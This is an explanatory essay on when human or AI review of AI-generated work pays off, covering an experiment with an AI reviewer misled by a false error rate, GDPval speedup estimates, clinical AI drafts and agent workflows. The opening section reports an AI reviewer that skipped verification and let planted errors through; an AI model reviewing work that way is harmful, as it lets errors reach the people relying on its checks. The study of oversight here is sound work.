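### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote short briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then reviewed each brief with a tool that showed one line of a company's accounts at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine lines was worthwhile if more than 4.5 per cent of briefs were wrong.

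In the main comparison, 12 of 40 briefs contained an error. When the reviewer knew the true rate of 30 per cent, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3 per cent, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and nine briefs (22.5 per cent) went out with a wrong figure. Based on the values in the instructions, the shorter reviews saved 21 minutes a brief but added 135 minutes of later trouble.

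The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed an error, so the damage came entirely from its failure to look up those lines. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, Sonnet 5.5 described the 3 per cent figure as unverified but did not check anything.

Skipping the check was sensible given the instructions, which put the error rate at 3 per cent, below the 4.5 per cent at which checking becomes worthwhile. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of giving reviewers a false error rate than about careless reviewers. A company could easily make the same mistake by copying a vendor's accuracy figure into its reviewer's prompt. Lijo tested only one reviewer model, using planted errors and explicitly stated prices, which a human reviewer would never see.

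Overestimating an AI's reliability wastes more time than underestimating it. In Lijo's original example, a checker who believes an AI is ten times as reliable as it is finishes about 12 minutes sooner but loses 33.5 minutes overall, provided that more than 8.5 per cent of drafts are wrong. A checker who believes the AI is ten times worse than it is wastes only 7 minutes.

### How much time is left after review?

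OpenAI's GDPval test uses tasks from 44 occupations, such as law, nursing and accounting. OpenAI said when it announced the test in 2025 that leading models could do the work roughly 100 times faster than experts. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) also estimates the effect of having an expert review the result.

Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves, and GPT-5 was about 90 times faster. But reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes, and graders preferred GPT-5's version to the expert's only 39 per cent of the time. If the expert reviews one attempt and does the task from scratch whenever it falls short, the work goes 1.12 times as fast as without AI. Allowing repeated attempts raises this to 1.39 times. With the older GPT-4o, reviewing and redoing the work took longer than doing it without AI.

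Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate in some ways understates the speedup, because experts would learn to write better prompts and review faster. The estimate also assumes that the expert redoes every failed draft from scratch. Lijo calculated that if repairs took no time, the speedup would be 3.56, and no improvement in accuracy could raise it further while every review takes 109 minutes. If experts still redid failed drafts from scratch, a newer model whose work was acceptable 80 per cent of the time would give a speedup of about 2.1.

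The estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud. Graders rated roughly 3 per cent of GPT-5's losing answers as catastrophic. That is less than 2 per cent of all its answers, but one of them could cost more than the value of the time saved on hundreds of tasks.

NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a ten-month study of more than 55,000 patient messages at a New York health system. Staff who started from an AI draft took a median of 331 seconds to reply, about 7 per cent less than the 355 seconds for those who wrote from scratch. Staff chose when to use a draft, so the drafts they used may have been for easier messages.

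*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that healthcare providers used an AI-drafted reply in only 19.4 per cent of the cases where they saw one. The system also wrote drafts for the 80 per cent of messages that nobody answered. If reading and rejecting a draft takes more than about six seconds, the time spent on rejected drafts cancels out the time saved by the others.

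A Dartmouth study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), suggests why the savings are so small. It compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written, and estimated how much the clinician would have had to add or delete. The best AI drafts would reduce editing by 25 to 26 per cent, and using another clinician's reply as the draft would reduce it by 24 per cent. Much of the editing therefore reflects differences between clinicians, which a more accurate AI would not remove unless it learned each clinician's habits.

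AI replies to patients can have real gaps. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 per cent of their replies, but AI models without special training or instructions did so in only 2 per cent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux who complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested that the medicine might require a change of diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

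Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the study, guesses that editing three-quarters of a draft may take longer than writing a new message, and that doctors would need to edit less than 30 per cent to benefit substantially. The study did not measure time, so it does not show that AI drafts slow doctors down. The 25 to 26 per cent figure also comes from a set of only 100 partly synthetic messages.

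Results for clinical notes are more favourable. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* combined 17 studies that included editing time and found that AI tools significantly reduced documentation time. The effects varied widely, and the pattern of results suggests that some studies with weaker findings went unpublished. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, 164 emergency clinicians spent about as long editing AI-assisted notes as ordinary ones (medians of 19.2 and 18.4 minutes), but finished the AI-assisted notes hours earlier because they started them sooner.

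Review can still be worth the time it takes. *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. It also cites a simulation in which editing a draft took an average of 4.5 minutes. At that rate, a clinician with 25 notes a day would spend nearly two hours editing them.

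People are poor judges of how much time they save. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that measured savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, an early trial, found no change in reading and writing times, but clinicians reported less exhaustion. Less exhaustion is a benefit because tired staff may leave, but it does not mean clinicians have time for more patients. Lijo notes that software developers in a 2025 study by the research group METR misjudged their speedup by about 40 percentage points.

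An organisation that measures time and errors can calculate what Lijo calls the break-even cost of an error, which is the time saved on each task divided by the increase in the error rate. In one experiment with management consultants, those using GPT-4 finished a difficult task 11.5 minutes sooner but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. The AI was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct.

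### Do better models make the extra steps unnecessary?

People who build AI systems disagree about how much of the system around a model will stay useful as models improve. There is good evidence for removing it. In March 2026, Anthropic described a system for building software in which one agent planned, one wrote the code and one tested the result. With Claude Opus 4.5, the system produced a working video game maker, while the same model working alone produced one whose game did not respond to the player. The full system cost more than 20 times as much as the model alone.

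Anthropic then switched to Opus 4.6 and removed parts of the system one at a time. The new model no longer needed its work divided into short stages, and the separate tester became "unnecessary overhead" on tasks the model could already do reliably. According to Anthropic, every added step is based on an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and these assumptions go out of date.

*It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) found that extra steps can reduce accuracy. A single agent answered 48 per cent of 200 questions about long documents correctly, while a workflow with the same computing budget answered 40.5 per cent correctly. This agrees with the earlier finding that extra agents help less as a single agent gets better. Lijo's drafter made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, and Sonnet 5.5 checked every line of 20 of them and corrected nothing. Drafting and reviewing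 those 20 cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet 5.5 write them alone. At the prices in that experiment, 67 clean audits would have been enough to justify dropping the review.

The same sources also show where added steps help. *It Takes Workflows* reports that the workflow beat the single agent by about 39 points on a harder version of the document questions, which required an agent to work out what to read and in what order. The test used a small model and questions designed to require coordination, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about ordinary work. Anthropic's tester still caught serious gaps in the music program that was Opus 4.6's most ambitious project, including a record button that did not record anything.

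Rare and inconsistent errors are a stronger reason to keep checks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When a model had to get the variants right on every repeated attempt, the average fell to 85.8 per cent.

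These figures do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved reading images. But they show why one successful trial proves little. A single-try error rate of 2 to 4 per cent is already well above Lijo's 0.85 per cent threshold. Inconsistency also matters for fairness, because two clinics with nearly identical applications could get different decisions.

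Ahuja found a similar gap between a good demonstration and reliable work. Of 72 combinations of model, task and instructions, 57 got at least one case entirely right in a single run. Only 32 met a stricter standard, which included 99 per cent accuracy and, where Ahuja could test it, the same answer each time. Ahuja based that standard on professional experience, and another firm might choose a different one.

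Ahuja found that having the models reread and correct their own output took 2.3 times as long as a plain answer, with no detectable gain in accuracy. Asking them to cite a source and state their confidence took little extra time and reduced the share of output that a person had to check from 100 to 49 per cent. However, in 3 of 20 cases, more than 1 per cent of the output would still have been wrong after that reduced review. On summaries of real filings, the models' stated confidence was almost useless for telling correct output from incorrect.

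Steps that compensate for a weakness in the model, such as dividing a task into small pieces or asking a weaker model for a second opinion, are therefore the strongest candidates for removal, because they lose their value as the weakness disappears. By contrast, a source check adds information that the model may not have had, and a limit on payments works however the agent reasons. Quick checks are also worth keeping for very reliable models. If software can find a wrong amount in one second and raises almost no false alarms, Lijo's threshold falls to about one error in 35,000 drafts.

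Organisations are also tempted to give better models more important work. In Lijo's model, the best checking time depends on the error rate multiplied by *c* − *R*, the extra cost of letting an error escape. If the error rate falls to a tenth of its previous level and the foundation then uses the AI for decisions where that extra cost is ten times as high, the best checking time stays the same. Developers can find that a checker has become useless on familiar tasks while their customers need one for new tasks.

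### When one answer is enough

A single-shot output can be good enough for several different reasons, each of which can stop applying.

| Reason | Example at the foundation | When it stops applying |
|---|---|---|
| The stakes are low | Suggesting titles for a staff newsletter | Somebody reuses the output for a decision |
| Mistakes are easy to reverse | Sorting applications into folders by region | Nobody notices a misplaced file before the deadline |
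| The user can see the error | Shortening a paragraph that the user wrote | The user asks about an unfamiliar subject |
| The measured error rate is below the threshold | Copying the requested amount from a standard form | The model, the form or the cost of a mistake changes |

The third reason, easy reversal, applies only if the user would notice the mistake before it affected anyone else. The programme officer can see that a shortened paragraph has lost its point, but the clinic's director has no way to tell which page the AI ignored. A low error rate also does not remove any legal right to human review.

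An organisation has to measure the error rate on its own work. In Ahuja's tests, every model extracted fixed fields from fund documents without error, but the models' average accuracy was only about 80 per cent when they reconciled a balance with a list of transactions. The documents in both tests were synthetic and cleaner than real ones. An organisation that used one overall error rate for "document work" would check the extraction too much and the reconciliation too little.

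The foundation can therefore decide this separately for each step. After 352 clean audits, it might stop checking the requested amounts on its standard form, while an officer continues to read the accounts behind every refusal. It should still audit a random sample of the amounts, and restart the count when it changes the model.
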